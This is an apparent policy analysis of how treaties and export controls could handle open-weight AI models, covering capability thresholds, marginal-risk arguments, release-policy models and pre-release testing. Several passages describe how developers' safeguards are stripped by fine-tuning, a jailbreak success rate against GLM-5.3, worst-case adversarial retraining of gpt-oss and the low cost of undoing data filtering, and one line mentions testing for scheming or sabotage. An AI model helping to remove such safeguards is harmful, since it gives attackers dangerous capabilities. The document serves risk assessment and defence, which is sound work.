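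Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, though Moonshot AI denies having done this for Kimi K3. Where distillation works, every improvement in a closed model sold to the public also gives competitors better training material. It may work less well for hacking, possibly because safeguards on closed models block many requests for attack code and leave few such answers to learn from. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly on cyber tests.

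Falling prices give people with limited budgets access to more capable models. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per solved task at advertised prices, against $15.17 for the equally capable Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents, against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. A cheaper model gives an attacker more attempts for the same money. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any earlier transformative technology. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier, so people who lack the hardware to run Kimi K3 will soon be able to run a smaller model that is just as capable.

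Training methods also improve, so reaching a given ability takes less compute over time. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scored 126 on Epoch's general index in March 2023. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the same ability would have taken about 8 × 10²³ operations by March 2026, below the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training. According to Epoch's data, the open model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 and took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of GPT-4's total.

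### How long a fixed threshold would stay above public models

Suppose a treaty had set its threshold in November 2026 at 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the record Claude Fable 5.2 set on 9 November. Epoch estimates that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, or 1.17 a month, since September 2024. At that rate, the lag in months times 1.17 gives the gap in points, and a gap divided by 1.17 gives the number of months needed to close it.

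| Epoch's figure for early 2026 | Gap | Best public score in November 2026 | Time until a public model reaches 174 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lag of 4 months (lenient test) | 4.7 points | About 169 | 4 months (March 2027) |
| Lag of 6 months (strict test) | 7 points | 167 | 6 months (May 2027) |
| Measured gap of 8 points | 8 points | 166 | 7 months (June 2027) |

The lenient lag is the wrong measure here, because a public model crosses the threshold only when it actually scores 174. The other two rows give fairly similar figures, which suggest that the threshold would stay above every public model for six or seven months. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, or six to just over nine months.

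The calculation assumes that the gap in November was the same as in the spring. Raschka's results provide a rough check on this. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index, and Fable 5.1 scores 166 on Epoch's index. If the two models also scored the same on Epoch's index, the gap would be 8 points.

It also assumes that developers keep publishing their best open models, and that those models improve by 14 points a year. That rate may be too low. The best closed score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 174 with Fable 5.2 fifteen months later, or about 19 points a year. At that rate, open models would close an 8-point gap in five months, compared with nearly ten months at 10 points a year.

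The best public score rises in jumps, so one large release could cross the threshold months before or after the calculated date. The floor could also cross the threshold before any tested model does, if someone modifies a public model or finds a better way to use it and does not report the result.

A threshold for hacking ability would need a separate calculation, because Epoch's cyber index has its own scale and the rate of 14 points a year applies only to the general index. In October, GLM-5.3 was 11 points behind the best closed models on the cyber index.

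## Setting a list's threshold when comparable models are already public

If a treaty had set its threshold in November 2026 at the record score of 174, a public model would probably have passed it by mid-2027. From then on, the treaty would restrict some closed-weight models that were no more capable than one anybody could download. Drafters could accept that or write an entry that covers only models better than the best public one. American export law has two versions of such a rule.

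### Fixed and moving thresholds

A fixed threshold is a number in the treaty, such as 10²⁶ training operations or a test score, which stays the same until the parties amend it. A moving threshold is calculated by a rule. In the simplest version, the threshold equals the capability floor, so a model is on the list only if it can do more than the best public model.

Suppose three closed-weight models score 168, 171 and 174 on Epoch's index, and the best public model scores 166. A developer in a country outside the treaty then publishes a model that scores 172.

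| Closed-weight model | Fixed threshold of 170 | Moving threshold before the release (166) | Moving threshold after the release (172) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores 168 | Not on the list | On the list | Not on the list |
| Scores 171 | On the list | On the list | Not on the list |
| Scores 174 | On the list | On the list | On the list |

The fixed threshold still restricts the model that scores 171, although a buyer who couldn't get it could download a slightly better one. The restriction loses the seller a sale without protecting anyone. But with a fixed threshold, companies know years ahead which models the list will cover, and no model comes off the list unless the parties agree. With a moving threshold, a company planning a training run can't know whether the list will cover the finished model, because that depends on what others publish in the meantime. A moving threshold can only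 rise, because the capability floor never falls.

A threshold can also rise on a timetable. The January 2025 rule did this for chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security capped the computing power that certain approved data-centre companies could install in each country, and scheduled the caps to rise eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. The bureau aimed to keep the caps about twelve months behind what the most advanced models would need. The threshold for a list of weights could similarly rise by, say, 14 points a year. Companies could plan around the timetable and a single release wouldn't change it, but the threshold would be wrong whenever progress was faster or slower than the drafters expected.

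### The foreign availability procedure

American export law has a procedure, dating from the cold war, for dropping controls that foreign suppliers have made pointless. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, anyone may submit evidence that a controlled item is available abroad. A company that has lost a licence application may also do so, within 90 days of the refusal. The bureau then has to establish four things, which published weights would mostly satisfy with ease:

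| What the bureau must find | Typical evidence | Equivalent for published weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The country concerned can actually get the item | Sales receipts, advertisements, shipping documents | A working download link |
| The source is outside the United States | A foreign maker's name and address | A foreign developer, or arguably a foreign site hosting an American model |
| The quantity is large enough to make the control ineffective | Production figures, stocks | One copy |
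| The quality is comparable | Samples, manuals, independent tests | Test results |

The Secretary of Commerce decides within four months of the start of the assessment. If the claim succeeds, the secretary removes the control for the countries concerned, or approves the disputed licence if there is no foreign-policy reason to refuse it. Similar items that are no more advanced come off the list too, so one comparable public model could lead to the removal of every less advanced closed model from the list.

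The president can override the finding for six months, and for up to twelve more if negotiations are making progress. During that time, the government must try to persuade the source country to stop supplying the item. If it succeeds, the United States keeps the control but lifts the licence requirement for any country that agreed to help. Otherwise, the control ends. A treaty could create a similar incentive by offering easier access to members' closed models to non-parties that stop their own developers from publishing comparable ones.

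The override would work less well for weights than for machine tools. A foreign government can order a factory to stop selling, but it can't withdraw weights its developers have already published, so the negotiations could only help with the next model. Four months is also about how far the best open models lag, by several estimates. A better public model might have appeared by the time the secretary had ruled on one release.

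Under the procedure, the secretary may not approve a licence that, added to earlier ones, would give a country enough to defeat the control. Without this rule, a company could reach that amount through a series of small licences, each justified by foreign supplies. The rule depends on counting quantities, which is of little use for a file that anyone can copy.

Developers may never have been able to use much of this procedure. It applies only to items that the government controls for national security, and the 2025 entry on weights formally rested on "regional stability" and anti-terrorism. It also doesn't require the government to review the encryption products that President Clinton moved to the Commerce Department's list in 1996. So for the older technology most like model weights, the government chose not to be bound by what was already available abroad. The text is also outdated, since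 its list of "controlled countries" still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004.

### The 2025 clause on weaker closed models

The January 2025 rule exempted closed-weight models that were weaker than the best open-weight model. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that nobody with hostile plans would steal such a model when a better one was free. It also wanted to reduce the rule's cost to developers of closed models.

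The binding text used training compute, although the bureau explained the clause in terms of how powerful a model was. An exporter had to identify the most advanced published model, then work out the number of operations, N, that the most efficient published methods would need to train a model that did equally well across widely used benchmarks. The entry did not cover a closed model trained with fewer than N operations. Since the entry already started at 10²⁶ operations, the effective threshold was the larger of 10²⁶ and N.

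Exporters could rely on the bureau's guidance, on technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), or on a ruling about their own model. Better training methods would not reduce N, so a model that had come off the list would stay off it.

The limit on further training of a published model also depended on N. The binding text set the limit's minimum at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so the limit was always a quarter of the effective threshold. The bureau's explanation instead gave the minimum as 2 × 10²⁵.

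Using compute as the measure could have defeated the clause's purpose. Kimi K2.5, for example, took only 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If it had been the best public model while the rule was in force, N would have been at most that number, far below 10²⁶. A closed model trained less efficiently, with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, would have stayed on the list even if it was weaker than Kimi K2.5.

The clause could also have freed a model stronger than anything public. The bureau believed that closed developers had secret methods that got more capability from the same compute. Suppose N was 3 × 10²⁶ and one developer's methods were twice as efficient as the published ones. Its new model, trained with 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations, would be off the list, although anyone using published methods would need 5.8 × 10²⁶ to match it. A treaty could avoid both errors by comparing models' test results instead of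 their training compute, but someone would then have to test every model near the threshold.

### One release changes every member's list

The 2025 clause did not limit who could publish the model or where. A release in Beijing could have ended controls on closed models in California, and under a treaty with a moving threshold it would end them in every member state at once. In the example above, the release by the non-party's developer removed the model that scored 171 from every member's list. If that developer had published a model that scored 175, the list would have been empty until someone trained a higher-scoring one.

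If publishing a model could raise the list's threshold, the parties would have no vote on the change. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than twenty years to make their first change to its schedules, but a single company could change this list in an afternoon. A government that disliked the treaty could stay outside it and pay a developer to publish a model. A company inside the treaty with a closed model just above the threshold might quietly welcome a foreign release, because it would no longer need licences.

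Using test scores makes the problem worse, because a developer could tune an open model to well-known benchmarks and so raise the threshold above closed models that are more dangerous. Private tests and separate thresholds for each danger would help.

The drafters could also have a release trigger a review instead of changing the list automatically. The American override works roughly like this, since the control stays in place while the government negotiates. But members that wanted to keep a control could prolong the review indefinitely, which would in practice leave the threshold fixed.

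### The marginal-risk argument

The case for a moving threshold rests on an argument about open-weight models generally. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) says that analysts should assess how much a release adds to the harm people can already do with closed models, web search and other existing tools. A model that describes a dangerous virus adds little if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

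Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst names a threat and who is likely to carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that only one was complete. They concluded only that the other six had not shown an added risk, not that those studies were wrong.

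"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" rated the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had free tools and defenders could use the same models with better access to their own systems. It found considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let people with no skill produce pictures of a particular person on a laptop or phone, and users could easily get round the safeguards.

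Kapoor and colleagues' answer on software flaws depended on the conditions of early 2024. They knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to find such flaws, and they assumed that better models would not drastically change the balance between attack and defence. GLM-5.3 can now build complete cyberattacks on its own, so an analyst following the same steps today might well reach a different answer.

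The method doesn't weigh risks against benefits, it can't deal with dangers nobody has thought of, and its results go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) agrees that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is cheap and available elsewhere, and it would reserve the heaviest testing for releases that exceed the best closed models. But it warns that a comparison on release day doesn't settle how much harm will follow. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, whose better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can get past its safeguards, which fine-tuning can weaken further.

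A new model's marginal risk depends on what the analyst compares it with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023 without modern AI, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. A moving threshold uses a post-AI baseline and updates it after every release.

### Small additions that add up

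If the baseline is updated as models are released, each release can look harmless while the total risk grows. Suppose an authority approves any release that raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by no more than 0.1 percentage points compared with what is already public. Twenty releases could then raise it by two points without breaking the rule. Something similar could happen with test scores. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored less than four points higher than Kimi K2.5, a gain that a reviewer might have thought too small to matter. Seven months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro probably scored about 14 points higher than K2.6.

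The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) especially criticizes judging an open release against earlier ones, which it calls a slippery slope because developers cannot take any of those models back. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk could rise undetected because companies use different baselines.

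*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes clauses in some companies' safety policies that let them weaken their safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Google DeepMind's framework allows this kind of comparison, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked it down for that. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says that if companies also count the models they expect from competitors, each could behave recklessly partly because it assumes that the others will.

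One reply is that defences improve too. If software makers fix every flaw that last year's models can find, those models become less dangerous, and the total risk can stay level while capabilities rise. The 2025 safety report makes this point alongside its warning. The argument is good where people install the fixes but weak for biological weapons, where a new defence may take years to develop.

A treaty body could also keep the comparison but fix the baseline. For example, it could measure every new model against the technology of 2023 and keep a running total of the added risk. GovAI lists the state of the world at some earlier date among the possible baselines, and notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk. The body should express the added risk in absolute terms, since, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out, a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart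 attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The objection is weaker against a strict moving threshold than against the company policies. If the list covers every model better than the best public one, publishing an unlisted model can't raise the floor, because that model is no better than what people already have. The floor can rise only if somebody outside the treaty publishes a better model, somebody breaks the rules, the authority approves the release of a listed model, or the tests miss a difference. Small differences are easy to miss, and if a treaty body cleared releases with a test as lenient as Epoch's, the floor could rise in a series of small, undetected steps.

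### Whom a restriction delays

Some people can get and use a public substitute much sooner than others, a difference that the word "comparable" hides. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses equations to compare how withholding a model affects different groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, have the means to look for substitutes. Defenders are scattered software maintainers and security teams, many with few resources. Opportunistic attackers will misuse a model if it is easy to get but won't go to much trouble to find one.

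Withholding a model makes adversaries and defenders wait until they find a substitute, through theft, training on a hosted model's answers, buying access from a middleman or downloading a foreign release. Commey assumes that a group's chance of finding one in the next week doesn't depend on how long it has already been looking. The group's average wait is then 1/λ years, where λ is its substitution rate per year. In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders wait 1.43.

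To compare the two over the long run, Commey adds up the years in which each has the capability and gives later years less weight, at a discount rate ρ of 0.35. Someone who has the capability from the start gets 1/ρ weighted years, or about 2.86. To see what someone who has to wait gets, imagine an alarm that may go off at any moment, at rate ρ, after which nothing counts. The person gets the share of those 2.86 years that equals the chance of finding a substitute before the alarm:

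weighted years of access = (1/ρ) × λ / (λ + ρ)

For adversaries the share is 0.95/1.30, or 73 per cent, which is 2.09 years. For defenders it is 0.70/1.05, or 67 per cent, which is 1.90 years. The share always rises with λ, so a restriction leaves more access to whichever group finds substitutes faster.

This doesn't mean that the developer should release the model. With the baseline rates, if the model stays restricted, an adversary has a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute after one year, and a defender has a 50 per cent chance. Release raises both to 100 per cent, so defenders gain more. But opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get a comparable model, so release raises their chance from roughly zero to 100 per cent. Release also helps adversaries more than defenders if defenders find substitutes faster. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release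 raises the adversaries' chance after one year by about 3.7 times as much as the defenders'.

### When fast adversaries tip the balance

In a simplified version of the equations, Commey shows that release becomes steadily more attractive as adversaries get faster at finding substitutes, because withholding the model prevents less of the harm they do. There may be a rate at which the better choice switches from control to release. To find it, first suppose that adversaries had no other route at all, and work out by how much control would be better. Then divide that by the total harm adversaries would do if they had the capability from the start. If the result is θ, the switch comes at:

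λ* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

With ρ at 0.35 and θ at 0.75, λ* is 1.05, which corresponds to an average wait of about eleven months. Release is better if adversaries would find a substitute sooner than that, and control is better if they would take longer.

The formula gives a switching point only when θ is between 0 and 1. If opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are large enough, θ is 1 or more, and control is better even if adversaries could get a substitute immediately. θ falls below 0 if the ordinary benefits of release are large enough, and release is then better even if adversaries would never find a substitute. A treaty body that considered only whether adversaries already had a substitute would miss both cases.

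### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. This works only if they have their protections running before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. The first part is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit, and the second is the chance that somebody finishes before the head start ends.

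Commey's example assumes a one-year head start, a deployment rate of 0.5 and a substitution rate of 4, so defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. The chance of success is 0.11, and even an unlimited head start would raise it only to 0.111. The baseline favours defenders much more, with a deployment rate of 2.5 and a substitution rate of 0.95, and there a six-month head start has about a 0.6 chance of success.

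Commey warns against treating the measured lag of open models as a waiting time, because it measures the gap between release dates. A state might steal the model sooner, while a small group might be unable to run the public substitute at all. If the four-month lag were used as the average wait in this formula, adversaries' rate would be 3 a year, and defenders deploying at 2.5 a year would succeed at most 45 per cent of the time.

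### Ranking four release policies

Commey then compares four policies in a fuller version of the equations, in which a large advantage for attackers does disproportionate harm. Commey scores the policies for the baseline on an arbitrary scale, where higher (less negative) is better, and then finds the best policy in each of 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, such as the amount of opportunistic misuse and the harm from being unable to recall the weights.

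| Policy | Baseline score | Best in this share of the 2,048 settings | Share when the inputs vary more widely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head start for defenders, then release with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

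The best head start in the baseline is 1.72 years, but Commey capped head starts at two years and cautions against treating the length as a recommendation. Safeguards improve the result because they deter some opportunistic attackers, even though sophisticated users can remove them.

Each share measures how much of a chosen range of inputs favours a policy. It is not a probability, because Commey chose the inputs to illustrate how the arguments work and did not estimate them from data. Controlled access comes out best in 7.7 per cent of the settings if the ranges are narrow and 32.3 per cent if they are wide. Within the main set of 2,048 settings, it comes out best in 2.5 per cent of the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2 per cent of the quarter with the most. Assumptions about the benefits of release matter at least as much as how quickly adversaries find substitutes. A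 defender of any of the four policies could find inputs that support it.

### What this means for a list

The equations are more useful for working out what to ask than for setting a threshold. Nobody has measured how long adversaries take to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, or how many opportunistic attackers a release would create. Commey also leaves the user to supply a value for the harm a catastrophe would do, and much of the disagreement about open weights is over that value.

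A larger difficulty for a treaty is that Commey assumes each group finds substitutes independently of the others. A foreign release, which is the event that would change a moving list, violates that assumption because it offers everyone the same substitute on the same day. Commey separately considers a state that already has a substitute. Withholding another model doesn't weaken that state, so control is justified only if the opportunistic misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh the lost benefits, including those to defenders.

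This supports taking a model off the list for some purposes and keeping it on for others. Once a comparable model is public, there is little point in requiring a licence to send closed weights to a company that could run the public one. It may still make sense to restrict publication of the closed weights if that model is much easier to run. If a company trained a model that was as capable as Kimi K3 but fitted on a laptop, a threshold based on scores alone would leave the company free to publish it, and many people who could not run Kimi K3 would gain its abilities. A moving threshold would therefore have to be based on comparisons between models that need similar hardware.

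## Testing a model before its weights are released

A capability threshold is only useful if somebody tests each model before its weights are released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from November 2026, describes how to do this step by step. It comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. The framework is voluntary, and Z.ai has an interest in rules that let it keep publishing models.

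### From submission to decision

Under the framework, the developer gives auditors full access to the weights and the model's internal workings, because anyone who downloads the model will have the same access. The auditors look for abilities that would cross a "red line", an unacceptable outcome in hacking, biology, chemistry, mass manipulation or loss of human control. "Yellow lines" are early warnings that call for stricter safeguards.

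The auditors also have to allow for changes that users will make to the model. A refusal is weak evidence of safety, since users can often remove safeguards that a developer adds after the main training. Concordia AI and Z.ai therefore recommend that reviewers modify the model themselves and measure the most dangerous version they can make. They call the result an upper bound on the danger, which seems too strong because an attacker with better data or more patience might make a more dangerous version. It is still a far better estimate than a test of the model as released.

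The reviewer compares the result with those of existing models to estimate the marginal risk. The reviewer also compares it with a danger threshold, which should be lower for an open-weight model than for a closed one. If a model can guide a trained biologist through most of a dangerous procedure, its developer might be able to offer it through a hosted service that checks customers' identities and blocks suspicious requests. But if the weights were published, anyone who downloaded them could run the model without those protections.

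Concordia AI and Z.ai do not say how much lower the threshold should be. They ask the reviewer to weigh where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do at its worst, and how well society could withstand the harm. This is sensible advice for one company, but two reviewers could follow it carefully and still disagree about the same model, so a treaty would have to specify whose judgement counts.

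The reviewer then puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Finding | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have modified to be harmful | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting sites | Restrict or stage the release, for example through a hosted service or access for vetted researchers |
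| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and assess the model again |

The yellow zone is awkward for developers that want to publish weights, because they have to decide at some point that the model has become green. The developer of a closed-weight model can stay in the zone indefinitely by filtering requests and checking users. If a model turns out to be red after release, the framework's only recommendations are for measures elsewhere in society. Under the framework, developers should also repeat the relevant tests whenever they materially change the training data, the training methods, the model's tools or the release method.

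### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI went through much of this procedure before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could train the larger model to a "High" level of danger in hacking or in biology and chemistry, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

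In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the part of an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build a similar model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods. They made one version that almost never refused a request, gave another extra training in biology and the use of a web browser, and trained a third on hacking challenges.

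One of the biology tests requires long written answers about the stages of making a biological weapon. The model intended for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version trained in biology beat the estimated expert score of 20 per cent. A reviewer who tested only the model intended for release would have missed this capability.

The trained model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues also compared it with o3, a closed-weight model that OpenAI had judged below High. The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of the four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On separate tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 model with a browser.

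The extra training in hacking made little difference. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and none of the models completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would probably attract attention by doing so on a live network.

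On most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. OpenAI had not trained those other models for harmful use, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, and OpenAI released the model.

An outsider cannot tell how close gpt-oss came to High. Scoring below o3 is reassuring only if o3 was well below the threshold, and a month earlier OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them.

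METR's review was narrow in other ways. OpenAI sent a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts of tests on a different model, o4-mini. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 suggestions, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine, though METR's table adds up to eight. METR could usefully judge how hard OpenAI had tried to make the model dangerous, but it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights and had no say in that decision. It also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account.

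### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access in controlled settings. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights.

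The reason for caution was GLM-5.3's skill at hacking. According to Z.ai's model card, it scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on real software flaws, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. On a similar test with 869 tasks and a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks, up from 39 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, but says its hacking ability grew faster than expected.

The delay applied mainly to downloads. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that paying customers could use the model through Z.ai's servers before the weights were released. The framework, which cites this release as a good example, describes a stricter order in which the security partners got access first, then a wider group of hosted users, and the weights were released last.

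The partners' findings are harder to establish. The model card has a long table of benchmark scores but no results from the safety evaluation. According to the framework, Z.ai completed its evaluations before publishing the weights, but the framework doesn't include the model's zone or the result that would have stopped publication. Fasano and colleagues later got past the model's safeguards at least 64 per cent of the time with simple techniques. Even perfect safeguards might not have lasted, because people could change the model after release in ways Z.ai acknowledged it could not control.

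The two weeks may have helped software maintainers more than they changed the model. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai published a register of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. But with Commey's baseline rates, a two-week head start on fixing software succeeds only about 9 per cent of the time.

Thinking Machines, an American company, brought in more outsiders before it released its Inkling models in July 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* names four organisations that tested them, including FAR.AI, which covered hacking and weapons of mass destruction, and Apollo Research, which looked for signs of scheming or sabotage. The company also trained versions that complied with harmful requests, and found them no more dangerous than open models already available to download. Its post gives no scores. As in the GLM-5.3 case, the company has yet to work out what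 evidence should justify moving from one stage of release to the next, which it acknowledges in the post.

### Describing the likely attacker

Whether someone could misuse a model depends on who is trying. OpenAI specified its attacker's budget and skills, but not how long the attacker would keep trying. It also excluded some cases, such as METR's example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for its own purposes and then publishes the result, which others misuse.

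Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers describe the attackers they have in mind before they run any tests. The paper, a master's project at Tsinghua University that appeared online in August 2026, uses six attributes:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field, such as virology
- organisational capacity
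- operational infrastructure
- financial capacity
- time horizon

Zhang compares naming the attacker in advance to registering a plan before a clinical trial. The developer can't then switch to a weaker attacker when the results look bad. Naming the attacker also makes results easier to compare. One test might find that a model gives no useful help to a lone novice with a month, and another that it helps a funded laboratory with two years. These findings are consistent, but without the attacker profiles they could seem to conflict.

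Profiles work less well if the reviewer treats each attacker separately. Concordia AI and Z.ai point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which novices can then download. So the profile of a novice has to include whatever more skilled people might publish. For an open-weight model, the strongest plausible attacker probably matters most, even if the reviewer is mainly worried about novices.

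### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer can lower the risk before there is a model to review. The most promising method is to filter dangerous material out of the data used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, so that the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of them, they first removed the roughly 8 per cent of pretraining documents that contained two or more terms from a list related to dangerous biology. The filtered models performed as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but much worse on the targeted biology. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this training more than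 ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining.

The filter could not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues think this matters less than it seems to, because a person who can find the passage can also read it.

But a filter that lasts ten times as long as other safeguards gives little protection if those safeguards cost almost nothing to remove. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take about ten hours on a single Nvidia H200 chip and cost about $50. This assumes that the attacker has suitable text and knows how to train a model, which not everyone does.

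Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiments on models that learn patterns in proteins, which could help someone design a dangerous virus. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses, mostly for one family, the retroviruses, but hardly changed their results on other proteins. Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost ability and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with the size of the model, so it might be much higher for one as large as Kimi K3.

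In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. These figures measure the model's medical ability at release, but a reviewer also needs to know how hard it would be to train the missing knowledge back in. On that measure, Rathi and Radford found their method about ten times as robust as a leading technique for removing knowledge from a finished model.

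A newer method makes relearning harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also trained the model, at intervals during pretraining, to do badly on medical text. At 1 billion parameters, restoring the lost knowledge took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. The same factor may not apply to the model in *Deep Ignorance*, but if it did, the cost of relearning would rise from $50 to about $1,000. That would deter some casual misusers, but not the attacker with a million dollars whom OpenAI considered.

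A partial filter may have no effect. OpenAI screened gpt-oss's training data for hazardous material and roughly halved several of its biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that the model was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, a comparable model whose biology data had not been cut.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Thinking Machines argues that much of biology consists of specific findings that a model has to read somewhere, such as which reagents work under which conditions. Hacking draws more on general programming skill, which developers want their models to have. GLM-5.3's jump in hacking ability came from practice after pretraining, so Z.ai could have limited it more easily by leaving out the exercises in finding flaws than by filtering documents.

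### What a review can miss

Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's parliament that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Developers of closed models face this problem too. In February 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 extensively and still could not confidently rule out that it might help a moderately resourced state to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could, however, keep monitoring the model's use after launch and restrict it if necessary.

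A review of a model can quickly go out of date. Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 within two months by further training alone, and a reviewer who had tested GLM-5.2 as released would have seen little sign of the jump in hacking ability that followed. A reviewer who had copied OpenAI's method of briefly training the model on hacking challenges might have missed it too, because that training barely improved gpt-oss, whereas Z.ai used a large and varied set of programming and security tasks. To find out what a model could become, a reviewer may need to train it on nearly the same scale as its developer would, which few reviewers can afford.

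Reviewers also cannot test every version that appears later. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 lists 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones, and popular models typically have more. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that tests that involve modifying models are especially hard to run across thousands of models because the training takes so much computing power.

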